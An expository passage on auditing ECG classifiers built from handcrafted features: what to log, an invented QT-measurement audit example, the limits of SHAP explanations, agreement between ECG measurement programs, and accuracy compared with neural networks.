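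If the new measurements differ from the old ones and the recomputed output is reasonable, the feature stage was at fault. If the measurements agree, the auditor should examine the classifier. If the measurements differ but the output hardly changes, the software made a measurement error that did not cause the decision. Two errors can also cancel out and give a correct diagnosis. Auditing only disputed results will miss these cases, so a hospital would have to audit some undisputed results as well.

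### What has to be logged

An auditor can carry out these steps months later only if someone has kept the necessary records.

| What to log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The original signal, with its sampling rate and filter settings | To measure the features again on the trace that the software analyzed |
| The ECG machine and the version of each stage of the software | To reproduce the original result |
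| The beats used, the median beat and the fiducial points in each lead | To see where each measurement came from |
| The full table of features, including missing values and how the software filled them | To compare old and new measurements |
| Other inputs, such as age, sex and medical history | To check facts that did not come from the ECG |
| The classifier's weights or trees, the score and the threshold in force | To recompute the output and the decision |
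| Any explanation that the software displayed | To know what the doctor saw |
| Corrections and final interpretation by staff, with names and times | To separate the software's errors from people's |

Drug regulators have experience with the first half of this list. Companies testing whether a new drug prolongs the QT interval used to send the FDA tables of measurements. As HL7's *Product RR aECG* explains, the agency could not systematically check the waveforms behind those tables or the places where someone had measured them. In 2001 it began an initiative to obtain both. HL7, a standards body for health data, worked with the agency and industry on a common file format, which became an approved US standard in 2004. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), reviewers use the marked waveforms to look for bias in QT measurement and to cross-check the submitted data. An archive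 built for this purpose came to hold more than three million marked ECGs, which shows that auditing measurements on a large scale is practical. However, the agency audits drug trials, not diagnoses, so it has no classifier to recompute.

Hospitals can also use the SCP-ECG format, an international standard since 2009 whose current ISO edition is *Health informatics* (ISO, 2023). A file can hold the original signal, the start and end of each wave, the measurements, the diagnosis and a record of later corrections, each with a time stamp (Rubel, Fayn and colleagues, *The History and Challenges of SCP-ECG*, 2021). But most of these sections are optional, and a valid file may contain only the signal and basic information about the patient and recording. The standard doesn't cover the classifier's internal logic, so the manufacturer or hospital has to archive the classifier separately.

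In practice, many hospitals keep much less. Rubel and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop SCP-ECG, say that most resting ECGs end up as paper or PDF files even though the machines record them digitally. They blame manufacturers' proprietary formats. Software can digitize a printout, but they doubt it can recover small Q waves or the exact timing between leads. Storage space is a poor reason to discard the signal. Kligfield and colleagues estimate that an uncompressed ten-second recording takes up at most about 100 kilobytes, so a million would fit in about 100 gigabytes.

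The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but the requirements are general enough that a manufacturer might meet them without storing any fiducial points. Under Article 12, high-risk systems have to record events automatically so that people can detect risks and monitor the system in use. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German technical association VDE, lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It also describes a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, under which logs would include time stamps, error details and component identifiers. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that this standard had reached its final draft but was not yet complete.

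Wearable devices make logging harder because the two stages may run in different places. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the device computes 40 features and a remote server classifies them. If such a device sent only the features and deleted the signal, nobody could measure the features again. Khalid and colleagues also consider attackers who alter the ECG in transit, and their system scores how far each input can be trusted. Without such a safeguard, an auditor could confirm every measurement on a falsified recording.

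### An invented example

The following patient and classifier are invented. The classifier estimates the probability that a specialist would advise changing a patient's QT-prolonging drug, and it alerts the doctor when the probability is at least 0.5. It uses two features, both in milliseconds:

z = 0.05(QTc − 460) − 0.02(QRS − 100)

probability = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A longer QTc raises the score. A wider QRS complex lowers it, because a wide QRS lengthens the QT interval even when the ventricles recover normally. The patient has an RR interval of 0.8 s and a QRS duration of 90 ms. The software measures a QT of 430 ms and issues an alert, which the patient's doctor disputes.

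The auditor recovers the recording, reruns the software and gets the same result. On the trace, the line marking the end of the T wave falls at the end of a small U wave and doesn't match the end of the T wave in any lead. A reader who uses the software's definition but leaves out the U wave measures a QT interval of 400 ms. The auditor then recomputes the output using Bazett's formula for QTc.

| Quantity | Software's measurement | Reader's measurement |
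|---|---|---|
| QT | 430 ms | 400 ms |
| QTc = QT/√0.8 | 481 ms | 447 ms |
| 0.05(QTc − 460) | 1.04 | −0.64 |
| −0.02(QRS − 100) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| z | 1.24 | −0.44 |
| Probability | 0.78 | 0.39 |

When the QT measurement is corrected, the probability falls from 0.78 to 0.39 and the alert disappears, so the error was in the measurement rather than the classifier's rule. The software should be fixed so that it no longer treats U waves as part of the T wave. Changing the classifier's weights instead would have altered the results of patients whose QT the software had measured correctly.

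The conclusion depends on how precisely the reader can measure QT. The probability reaches 0.5 at a QTc of 456 ms, or a QT of about 408 ms at this heart rate. Experts can easily differ by 10 ms, and a second reader who measured 410 ms would get a probability of 0.53 and keep the alert. The misplaced fiducial point is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the reader's measurement of 400 ms. An accurate audit report would record that the software measured the wrong wave and that the corrected result is close to the threshold.

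Using a different definition of the QT interval could also have misled the auditor. Suppose there had been no U wave and the software's 430 ms was correct by its own definition. An auditor using the tangent method might have measured 412 ms, which is shorter by 18 ms, the average difference that Alqarawi and Allwaim found. The recomputed probability would have been 0.56 instead of 0.78, although the software had made no mistake. The classifier's developers would have fitted its weights to the software's longer QT values, so entering a tangent measurement in the formula makes the risk look too low.

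Suppose the same classifier flags a second patient with the same heart rate and QT of 430 ms, but a QRS duration of 150 ms. Two readers confirm both measurements. The score is 1.04 − 1.00 = 0.04, and the probability is 0.51, just enough for an alert. A cardiologist objects that the wide QRS explains the long QT. For patients with a QRS of 120 ms or more, Alqarawi and Allwaim subtracted the QRS duration in excess of 100 ms from QTc, which here would give 481 − 50 = 431 ms, a normal value. The classifier corrects for less of the QRS width. Its weights are 0.02 for QRS and 0.05 for QTc, so 50 ms of extra QRS width offsets only 20 ms of QTc.

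Here the dispute is about the weights, and the auditor can state it exactly as whether the classifier should subtract 0.02 or 0.05 for each extra millisecond of QRS. With 0.05, this patient's probability would be 0.19. Deciding which weight is better requires the outcomes of many patients with a wide QRS, to check whether the predicted probabilities match how often specialists changed the drug. Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise check of this kind. Resolving a dispute about weights therefore usually takes a research project, though a reader with calipers can often settle one about measurement from a single recording.

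### When the classifier is an ensemble of trees

Many classifiers that use tables of ECG features are ensembles of small decision trees, such as XGBoost. One tree might add 0.3 to the score if QTc is over 460 ms and the QRS is under 120 ms, and subtract 0.1 otherwise. An auditor can still correct the QT interval and recompute the score. But QTc no longer has one weight that a cardiologist could question, because its effect depends on the other features. The score also changes in jumps, so correcting QTc from 481 to 462 ms might change nothing, while correcting it to 459 ms might change the score sharply.

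Developers often use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to show how much each feature contributed to a score. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average output and adds the patient's feature values one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. The size of the change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature *i* among *n* features is

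φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of features that excludes *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected output given only the patient's values for the features in S. The sum runs over every such set. The average output plus the contributions of all the features equals the patient's score exactly.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 166 features would have about 10⁵⁰ sets. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) uses Tree SHAP, a faster algorithm that takes advantage of the structure of the trees. In *Benchmarking Approaches*, Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese trained XGBoost on the Glasgow program's measurements and charted how each measurement had moved the score for individual ECGs. A cardiologist who saw QRS duration at the top of such a chart would know to check that measurement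 first.

SHAP helps explain how the classifier weighed the features, but it cannot show whether the measurements were right. For the first invented patient, a SHAP chart would probably have shown the long QTc as the main reason for the alert. That would have described the classifier correctly, even though the QTc was wrong. Khalid and colleagues use a language model to turn SHAP values into a written report, and a well-written paragraph about a prolonged QTc might make a doctor less likely to measure it again.

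Correlated features cause a different problem. QT and QTc carry much of the same information, and no single division of the credit between them is obviously right. For example, a model might give a score of 2 if QTc is long and 0 if it is not. If half of the patients have a long QTc, the average score is 1. If those same patients, and no others, also have a long QT, each of them scores 1 above the average, and SHAP has to divide that difference between the two features.

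How SHAP splits the credit between QT and QTc depends on how it treats features it has not yet added. One method fills them in with values from other patients at random, ignoring correlations. Adding QT then has no effect because the model never uses it, so QTc gets all the credit. The other method takes correlations into account. A long QT then implies a long QTc, so adding either feature first raises the expected score to 2, and adding the other doesn't change it. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets half the credit.

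| Feature that the model uses | How SHAP fills in missing features | Credit to QT | Credit to QTc |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTc | Ignoring correlations | 0 | 1 |
| QTc | Respecting correlations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| QT | Ignoring correlations | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a training algorithm could use either feature in these data without any change in accuracy, and a small difference in the data might decide which one it used. Two models could then give every patient the same score but different explanations. One way of filling in features gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, and the other tests the model on impossible patients, such as one whose QT, RR and QTc don't fit Bazett's formula.

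Large tables probably contain many overlapping features. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models* (2026) gave XGBoost up to 166 handcrafted features, and accuracy rose more slowly after about 60, which suggests that many of the others mostly repeated information the model already had. Explanations may look stable despite this overlap. In *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026), the ten most influential features were largely the same in 20 random resamples of the data. This is reassuring about chance variation between samples, but a method can consistently divide credit among overlapping features in an arbitrary way.

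An auditor can avoid much of the ambiguity by treating related features as a group. QT and QTc together receive 1 in all three rows of the table. For a disputed measurement, a better method is to correct the QT interval, update everything that depends on it and rerun the trees. This shows the doctor whether the alert would have appeared if the software had measured the QT correctly.

### Limits of separating the stages

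Separating the two stages does not make learned features easier to read. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an ECG foundation model to estimate the probabilities of familiar ECG diagnoses. A second model uses a curve for each diagnosis to convert its probability into points, then adds up the points. Anyone can see from the curves how much each diagnosis contributed to the result, without SHAP. But if the foundation model gives left bundle-branch block a probability of 0.7, there are no fiducial points to inspect, and other information can leak through the probability, as in a concept bottleneck.

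Some handcrafted features are almost as hard to check as learned ones. The ejection fraction model in *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* relies partly on spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a signal's energy is spread across frequencies. A second program can recompute it from the formula, so an audit is possible, but a doctor can't measure it with calipers or easily judge whether a value is plausible.

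An audit also cannot show what the features omit. The invented classifier gives the same score to any two patients with the same QTc and QRS duration, even if one has a dangerously low potassium level. An auditor would find the measurements and arithmetic correct for both patients. In Tran and colleagues' case, the doctors measured the QT by hand because they knew about the patient's potassium level, her extra beats and her anorexia. To notice a missing feature, someone has to look at the whole trace and the patient as well as the table.

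Some ECGs have no feature table to audit. Bickmann and colleagues had Glasgow measurements for only about 46% of the labelled ECGs in their study. They suggest that the software may have failed to find landmarks such as the QRS complex, and they consider a network more practical for abnormal ECGs that the feature stage cannot measure. A hospital that used only the feature-based classifier would have to send those recordings to a human reader.

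Finally, an audit can confirm that a probability of 0.39 is below a threshold of 0.5, but it can't justify the threshold. If the invented classifier issued alerts at 0.3, the first patient would have triggered one with either QT measurement. Decision curve analysis compares thresholds by their net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms among n patients, and t is the threshold. One false alarm cancels the benefit of one true alarm at a threshold of 0.5, but it takes four at 0.2. Choosing the threshold therefore means judging how harmful a needless change of drug is compared with a missed danger.

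*Predicting Chest Radiograph Findings from Electrocardiograms Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) applied this analysis to a model based on ECG features and found the greatest net benefit at low thresholds. Net benefit tends to be highest there for any reasonable model, because the formula gives false alarms less weight as the threshold falls, so the result doesn't show that a low threshold is best. Doctors and patients have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one true case, because ECG measurements can't determine that number.

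## How reliable handcrafted measurements are

A handcrafted feature is verifiable in practice only if measuring it again gives nearly the same value. ECG programs mostly achieve this for the standard intervals in healthy people, but they are less reliable on small waves and abnormal ECGs. Some handcrafted features also have no meaning that a doctor could check.

### Agreement between programs

Strodthoff and colleagues ran three measuring programs, GE's 12SL, the Glasgow program and the open-source ECGDeli, on the PTB-XL collection, and each processed nearly all of the 21,799 ECGs. The two commercial programs' measurements agreed very well for features that describe the beat as a whole. For most standard intervals and amplitudes in single leads, their measurements correlated above 0.9.

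The programs agreed least on R′ and S′, the second upward and downward deflections of the QRS complex. Strodthoff and colleagues suggest that these small waves are harder to detect and that the programs may define them differently. Both commercial programs are closed source, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right. The disagreement matters because an R′ in lead V1 or V2 is one of the three findings that define right bundle-branch block. ECGDeli matched the commercial programs on many intervals but did worse on the heights of the P, Q and S waves. Its developers cannot guarantee that it works across a wide range of diseases.

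A correlation of 0.9 says little about the size of the disagreement. A constant error doesn't change it, as the example of a network that adds 20 ms to every QRS duration showed. It also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. If two programs' values have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the differences between the programs have a standard deviation of

D = s√(2(1 − r))

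Suppose two programs measure the QT interval in a mixed group of patients, where it has a standard deviation of 45 ms. If their measurements have a correlation of 0.9, the differences between them have a standard deviation (D) of about 20 ms. In a healthy group with a QT standard deviation of 26 ms, the same D would give a correlation of only 0.70. Two programs can therefore rank patients in much the same order and still disagree about which of them have a prolonged QT.

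### Differences in milliseconds

*Comparison of automated interval measurements by widely used algorithms in digital electrocardiographs* (Kligfield, Badilini and colleagues, 2018) compared seven commercial and academic programs on 800 ECGs. A quarter came from healthy people and a quarter from healthy people who had taken moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval. The rest came from patients with inherited long QT syndrome type 1 or type 2. The table gives each program's average measurements, in milliseconds, for two of the groups.

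| Program | QRS, healthy | QRS, type 1 | QT, healthy | QT, type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPS | 91 | 89 | 397 | 434 |
| GE (12SL) | 89 | 80 | 403 | 442 |
| Glasgow | 91 | 87 | 408 | 444 |
| MEANS | 96 | 87 | 408 | 441 |
| Mortara | 94 | 89 | 400 | 433 |
| Philips | 93 | 94 | 406 | 444 |
| Schiller | 94 | 86 | 406 | 438 |

Across all 800 ECGs, the average measurements from any two programs differed by at most 3.6 ms for the PR interval, 8.1 ms for the QRS duration and 9.3 ms for the QT interval. Kligfield and colleagues consider these differences clinically small.

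The differences between programs vary, however, so subtracting a fixed number would not remove them. GE's program measured the QRS complex as 9 ms narrower in type 1 patients than in healthy people, while the Philips program measured it as 1 ms wider. A classifier trained on GE's measurements could learn to associate a narrow QRS with the syndrome, and that association would fail on a Philips machine. Both programs measured the same ECGs, so the discrepancy can't be due to the type 1 group containing more women, who tend to have a shorter QRS.

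Two programs can differ by much more on an individual ECG than they do on average. In patients with type 2, two programs' QT values for the same ECG were 12.6 ms apart on average, with a standard deviation of 17.2 ms. De Bie, Diemberger and Mason (2020), in *Comparison of PR, QRS, and QT interval measurements*, played more than 2,000 ECGs through seven commercial machines. After they corrected for each program's usual offset, three quarters of the QT values were within 6 to 10 ms of the median program, depending on the machine. On the hardest 2% of ECGs, some programs' errors were twice as large as others'.

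Programs also differ from human readers. *False Negative ECG Device Results May Increase the Risk of Adverse Events* compared machine measurements with those of a central laboratory on 261,572 ECGs from cancer drug trials. The corrected QT differed by only 1.8 ms on average, but the standard deviation of the differences was 16.0 ms. If the differences follow a bell curve, the two measurements would differ by more than 30 ms on about one ECG in 20.

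When two measurements differ, nobody can say which is correct, because medicine has no precise definition of the end of the QRS complex or of the T wave. Each manufacturer uses its own method. To find the end of the T wave, the Philips program draws a straight line from the wave's peak to a point beyond its end, and picks the point where the trace is farthest from that line. Schiller's program uses the point where the combined rate of change in three leads settles at a minimum. Kligfield and colleagues deliberately used no reference values, partly because declaring one manufacturer's method more correct would have turned their study into a commercial contest.

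Measurements made by hand with calipers are also imprecise. The printed line on a paper ECG can easily be 0.5 mm wide, which is 20 ms at the usual paper speed, according to *Sources of QTc variability*. The paper questions whether doctors should rely on manual measurement alone and suggests that visually checking the machine's measurement may be more reliable.

Measurements of change are more dependable than absolute values. All seven programs measured an average QT 10.3 to 11.8 ms longer in the moxifloxacin group than in the untreated group, although their absolute values differed by about as much as the drug's effect. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug has lengthened a patient's QT should therefore use the same program for the ECGs taken before and after the drug.

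Even one program can give inconsistent results. *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation* (Huynh, Tran and Tran, 2026) describes a device that feeds known signals into an ECG machine. When the researchers changed only the signal's amplitude, a commercial machine's QRS duration reading rose from 82.5 to 104.1 ms. They couldn't confirm the cause because the machine's algorithm is closed.

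### What the international standard allows

The international standard for ECG machines, IEC 60601-2-25, limits the average and standard deviation of a program's errors. *Pre-Hospital Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Tele-Electrocardiography System* (2018) lists the limits and tests ecgpuwave, a freely available program, against them. Krasteva, Stoyanov and colleagues (2024), in *Delineation of 12-Lead ECG Representative Beats Using Convolutional Encoder–Decoders*, tested a neural network they had trained to reproduce the Schiller program's measurements. Each cell below gives the average error, then the standard deviation, in milliseconds.

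| Measurement | Limit | ecgpuwave | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-wave duration | ±10, 15 | 7.4, 10.3 | 2.6, 11.0 |
| PR interval | ±10, 10 | 2.5, 10.7 | 0.9, 5.8 |
| QRS duration | ±10, 10 | 7.8, 14.5 | −2.4, 5.4 |
| QT interval | ±25, 30 | −7.6, 35.3 | −0.7, 10.3 |

The network measures named intervals accurately enough to meet every limit in the standard, while ecgpuwave exceeds the permitted standard deviation for three of the four measurements. This is stronger evidence of accuracy than the correlations for ECGXtract, because it gives the errors in milliseconds.

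The limits are loose compared with the thresholds doctors use. A program may overestimate the QT interval by 25 ms on average and still pass. For a man with a heart rate of 75 and a true QT of 400 ms, that bias would raise Bazett's QTc from 447 ms, which is normal, to 475 ms, which is prolonged. The permitted 10 ms error in QRS duration is as wide as the range that defines incomplete right bundle-branch block, 110 to 120 ms.

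A program could also meet the test's limits despite making dangerous errors on several difficult ECGs. Krasteva and colleagues explain that the test uses 100 ECGs from a European reference database, and that testers discard the eight largest deviations before calculating the average and standard deviation.

The standard applies to global intervals, not to those in a single lead. According to *IEC 60601-2-25 CSE database*, a guide by the testing specialist MEDTEQ, the QRS complex in the database's first ECG has a global duration of 127 ms but looks only about 100 ms wide in lead I. A doctor who checked the machine's global value against lead I alone would wrongly conclude it was about 27 ms too long. The same guide says that machines that don't display global intervals are exempt from this test.

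### Agreement with cardiologists' labels

Strodthoff and colleagues also compared the diagnostic statements from 12SL with the labels that cardiologists had given the same ECGs. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between two sets of yes-or-no answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of ECGs given the label by both 12SL and the cardiologists, TN the number given it by neither, FP the number given it only by 12SL, and FN the number given it only by the cardiologists. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median across 94 terms was 0.45, but values for individual terms varied widely.

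| Label | ECGs labelled by cardiologists | ECGs labelled by 12SL | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,514 | 1,396 | 0.89 |
| Complete right bundle-branch block | 541 | 721 | 0.82 |
| First-degree block | 793 | 1,240 | 0.52 |
| Sinus bradycardia (a slow but otherwise normal rhythm) | 637 | 3,476 | 0.38 |
| Prolonged QT | 117 | 636 | 0.18 |

These figures compare diagnoses rather than measurements, so they are not evidence that 12SL measures the QT interval badly. Two readers who agree on a QT of 440 ms can disagree about whether it is prolonged, because they use different correction formulas or limits. A cardiologist may also leave out a mildly long QT when the ECG shows something more urgent.

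Sinus bradycardia shows how much such habits can matter. The coefficient is only 0.38, even though heart rate is one of the easiest quantities to measure. Judging by the counts, 12SL matched about 610 of the cardiologists' 637 labels and added nearly 2,900 of its own. The cardiologists probably used a lower limit for a slow heart rate or didn't record mild cases.

The same calculation gives a different result for prolonged QT. Only about 50 ECGs had the label from both sources, so 12SL missed more than half of the cases that cardiologists had labelled. Stricter cardiologists would explain the software's 580 or so extra cases but not the ones it missed. Measurement errors or different correction formulas may explain some of the missed cases. A researcher could check by remeasuring the disputed ECGs and comparing the results with the QT values from 12SL and the Glasgow program, which are included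 in the dataset.

Doctors recognize atrial fibrillation by an irregular rhythm without P waves, so a high agreement coefficient of 0.89 for this diagnosis is not evidence that 12SL measures the QT interval or P-wave width accurately.

### When measurement fails

Some features are missing because the wave doesn't exist. In atrial fibrillation there is no P wave and so no PR interval, and the cell in the table should be empty. When Krasteva and colleagues extracted 24,232 representative beats from PTB-XL, the Schiller program found no P wave in 13.5% of them. Many of these were from patients with atrial fibrillation or a pacemaker, or were extra beats that began in the ventricles.

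A program may also overlook a P wave that is there. Before the comparison of seven programs, one investigator removed every ECG that was too noisy or had no identifiable P wave. Even so, the Mortara program gave no PR interval for 15 of the 800 ECGs, while GE's gave one for all 800. A PR interval can be missing because the P wave is absent or because the program overlooked it, so a classifier that treats a missing interval as a sign of atrial fibrillation could be misled by a faint P wave.

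P waves are hard to measure even when the software finds them. Gjika, Sbrollini and colleagues compared four commercial programs with manual measurements that two cardiologists had reviewed (*Inter-System Agreement on P-Wave Measures Across Four Automated ECG Interpretation Algorithms*). All four programs underestimated the P wave's duration, by 8 to 14 ms on average. For each program, 95% of the differences fell within a range about 50 ms wide, which is large for a wave that counts as prolonged above 120 ms. The programs agreed much better on the wave's height, because a small error in locating its start or end changes the measured duration directly but hardly affects the peak. The team had chosen 100 of the 140 ECGs for their unusual P waves, so the results would probably be better in ordinary patients.

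Noise can hide the start or end of any wave. A median beat removes noise that varies from beat to beat, but it can't remove a disturbance that recurs at the same point in every beat. Kligfield and colleagues excluded very noisy ECGs, so their results show how the programs perform on fairly clean recordings.

Wide and paced beats are also hard to measure. The end of a wide QRS complex may slope gradually into the next part of the trace, without the sudden change that software uses to detect it. A pacemaker's electrical spike just before the QRS complex can make its start look too early. If a pacemaker triggers only some of the beats, the software's width will differ from a doctor's when one measures the paced beats and the other measures the rest. Correlations for all of PTB-XL reveal little about paced beats, because only 296 of its recordings (about 1%) have a pacemaker label.

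It is less clear that software often fails to produce any measurements at all. Bickmann and colleagues suggested this might be why they had Glasgow features for only about 46% of their ECGs. But they took the features from the dataset of Strodthoff and colleagues, which covers nearly every recording. If the program had failed on abnormal ECGs, most of the normal ones should still have had features, but only 45.3% did, compared with 47.6% of those with a heart attack. The similar rates suggest a problem in how the team selected or matched the data, although nobody has established the cause. The 46% figure is therefore not good evidence that feature-based classifiers can't handle half of all ECGs.

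### Designed features that nobody can read

Experts can write down the formula for a feature without giving it a meaning that a doctor would recognize. Wong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Multilabel 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Classification Using Gradient Boosting Tree Ensemble*, used general-purpose software to compute 763 features from one representative beat in each lead, 763 from a longer stretch of the recording and 53 from the rhythm. With the patient's age and sex, this gave

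12 × (763 + 763 + 53) + 2 = 18,950 features.

The handcrafted features include measures of entropy, Fourier coefficients and the coefficients of equations that predict each sample from earlier ones. At one minute per feature, checking all of one patient's features would take more than 300 hours. The team kept the 1,000 most useful features for its final classifier, and checking those would still take about 17 hours per patient.

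Many of the features are also near-duplicates. The final 1,000 include 172 rhythm features, but the software computes only 53 different ones, so the rest must be the same quantities measured on other leads. All twelve leads record the same heartbeats, so these copies should be almost identical unless the software missed or misplaced a beat in one lead.

Wavelet features are fewer but not much easier to interpret. The simplest wavelet method replaces each pair of neighboring samples, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The first number captures the slow part of the signal and the second the fast part. Repeating the step on the slow parts separates the signal into several scales, from rapid changes like those in the QRS complex to gradual ones like the T wave.

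Adeleye and Elbattah (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Feature Extraction Methods for ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, used a smoother wavelet and summarized its coefficients with statistics such as variance and kurtosis, which reflects how extreme the largest values are. With a few simpler features, this gave 212 numbers per beat. They argue that clinicians can potentially relate wavelet coefficients to the trace, because each one belongs to a particular time and scale. This is reasonable for a single coefficient, but the kurtosis of a whole set does not belong to any particular time. As with spectral entropy, a second program can recompute it, but no cardiologist knows its normal range. They concede that another method they tested, borrowed from speech recognition, gives features with no clear physiological meaning.

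### Comparing whole beats

A more readable alternative is to compare the shape of a whole beat with that of a normal one. In *Motif-based morphology signatures for interpretable ECG screening and monitoring*, Bijlani and Villarroel (2026) represent each ten seconds of recording by a motif, the beat most similar to the others. Their program calculates the motif's distance from a template, which is a typical beat from healthy men aged 20 to 30. For long recordings, it can also measure how far the patient's beats drift from the patient's first motif.

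Dynamic time warping computes the distance by stretching parts of two signals to line them up, then adding up the remaining differences. In PTB-XL, abnormal ECGs were generally farther from the template than normal ones. The effect sizes correspond to an AUROC between about 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the diagnosis. Conduction disorders had the largest distances.

A doctor can lay the patient's beat over the template and see where they differ, which is much easier than interpreting a wavelet statistic. But the distance computed between them can miss differences that matter. Time warping gives the sequences 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0 a distance of zero, although the peak lasts twice as long in the second. A wide QRS complex may therefore score as closer to a narrow one than it should. The program also scales every beat to the same height, which hides the tall waves that suggest a thickened heart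 muscle.

Heart rate can also affect the result, even though the program stretches every heartbeat to 650 samples to prevent this. The QRS complex hardly shortens when the heart speeds up, so it takes up more of the 650 samples and looks wider. A QRS of 100 ms takes up 65 samples at 60 beats per minute but 108 at 100 beats per minute.

Bijlani and Villarroel used only one lead, and they warn that an artifact recurring in every beat could become part of the motif. A template built from young men's ECGs may also make a healthy older woman's ECG look abnormal. To explain a large distance from the template, their program charts how each interval and amplitude differs from it. These charts depend on fiducial points, so a misplaced end of the T wave would make them wrong too.

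## How much accuracy handcrafted features give up

The accuracy lost by using handcrafted features depends on the task. For rhythm diagnoses, models built on these features are about as accurate as neural networks. For structural heart disease, which doctors confirm with an echocardiogram, neural networks are more accurate, and the best recent ones are clearly so.

### Structural heart disease

The most detailed recent comparison is *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models*, from April 2026. It used EchoNext, a public collection of 100,000 ECGs from adults at Columbia University's medical center who had an echocardiogram within a year of the ECG. The task was to detect six abnormalities: an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a thickened left ventricle, a narrowed aortic valve, a leaking mitral valve, a leaking tricuspid valve, and a weak right ventricle. The training set had 72,475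 ECGs, and the test set had 5,442, one per patient.

For the handcrafted approach, the open-source package NeuroKit2 computed 166 features from each recording, covering the timing and shape of the waves, the signal's frequencies and the relationships between leads. XGBoost then fitted a separate set of trees for each abnormality. The neural networks took the waveform itself as input. One started from random weights, and the others were fine-tuned foundation models. One version of the foundation model ECG-FM also had extra training on EchoNext waveforms, without labels, before fine-tuning. The scores below are averages over the six abnormalities.

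| Model | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 166 features with XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.329 |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.825 | 0.383 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.818 | 0.378 |
| ECGFounder | 0.823 | 0.374 |
| ECG-FM | 0.839 | 0.405 |
| ECG-FM with extra training on EchoNext | 0.850 | 0.417 |

Fine-tuning more of ECG-FM's layers raised its best scores slightly, to 0.851 for AUROC and 0.430 for the area under the precision-recall curve. The handcrafted features therefore scored 0.049 lower in AUROC than the best network. The gap is easier to see in the precision-recall area, where random guessing would score about 0.10 and the best network scored 31% higher than the features.

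An ordinary network trained from scratch recovers about half of the AUROC lost by using handcrafted features. ECG-FM recovers the other half through its earlier training on other ECGs and its extra training on EchoNext. Two other foundation models did no better than the network trained from scratch, so a team that had tried only those would have estimated the loss from handcrafted features at about 0.02.

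The paper gives no confidence intervals. About 286 of the test patients had a narrowed aortic valve, so by a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.85 for that condition has a margin of error of about ±0.03. The averages over six conditions vary less by chance, and all the models were tested on the same patients. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.049, but it could explain differences of 0.005 between networks.

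All the patients came from one health system. It is also unclear which abnormalities account for the loss in accuracy, because the paper reports scores by condition only for ECG-FM, which reached 0.904 for a low ejection fraction and 0.767 for a thickened ventricle.

Detecting a low ejection fraction is the main example used to argue for learned features. In *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks*, Harvey, Shomaji and colleagues (2025) tried to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less, using ECGs from the University of Kansas Medical Center that had an echocardiogram within 45 days. Tree-based models fitted to standard summary measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration, had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.909 for a convolutional network given the full recording.

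This gap is three times as large as the one in EchoNext, probably in part because a few summary measurements capture little of the waveform's shape. Harvey and colleagues point out that left and right bundle-branch block can produce identical summary values although the beats look completely different. The two models also had different test sets, of 30,554 and 15,987 ECGs, so the gap is approximate.

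At a specificity of 90%, the summary measurements identified 55% of the patients with a low ejection fraction, and the network identified 74%. If 20 people in a group of 1,000 had the condition, the measurements would find about 11 of them and the network about 15, and each would produce 98 false alarms. The measurements would therefore miss about four more patients than the network, which is a substantial loss for a screening program.

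In emergency care, *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (2024) also found that replacing ECG features with raw waveforms significantly improved the prediction of both diagnoses and clinical deterioration. However, routine clinical data, including trends in vital signs and laboratory values, predicted deterioration better than either form of ECG data.

### Heart attacks and an inherited disease

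Neural networks do not beat handcrafted features in every recent test. Ji, Riek and colleagues (2026), in *Novel machine learning fusion architectures integrating electrocardiogram representations*, studied ECGs that ambulance crews in three US cities had recorded from patients with chest pain. The aim was to detect acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina, and its most urgent form, a heart attack from a blocked coronary artery. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, used 417 handcrafted features, and a convolutional network used median beats. Both were trained on 8,912 ECGs. The table shows AUROCs in 741 test patients, with 95% confidence intervals.

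| Outcome | Patients with it | Handcrafted features | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 125 | 0.870 (0.832–0.907) | 0.854 (0.808–0.892) |
| Blocked artery | 62 | 0.927 (0.877–0.969) | 0.939 (0.901–0.972) |

The intervals overlap so much that either approach could be better for either outcome. A network given the whole recording, or trained on more patients, might have done better.

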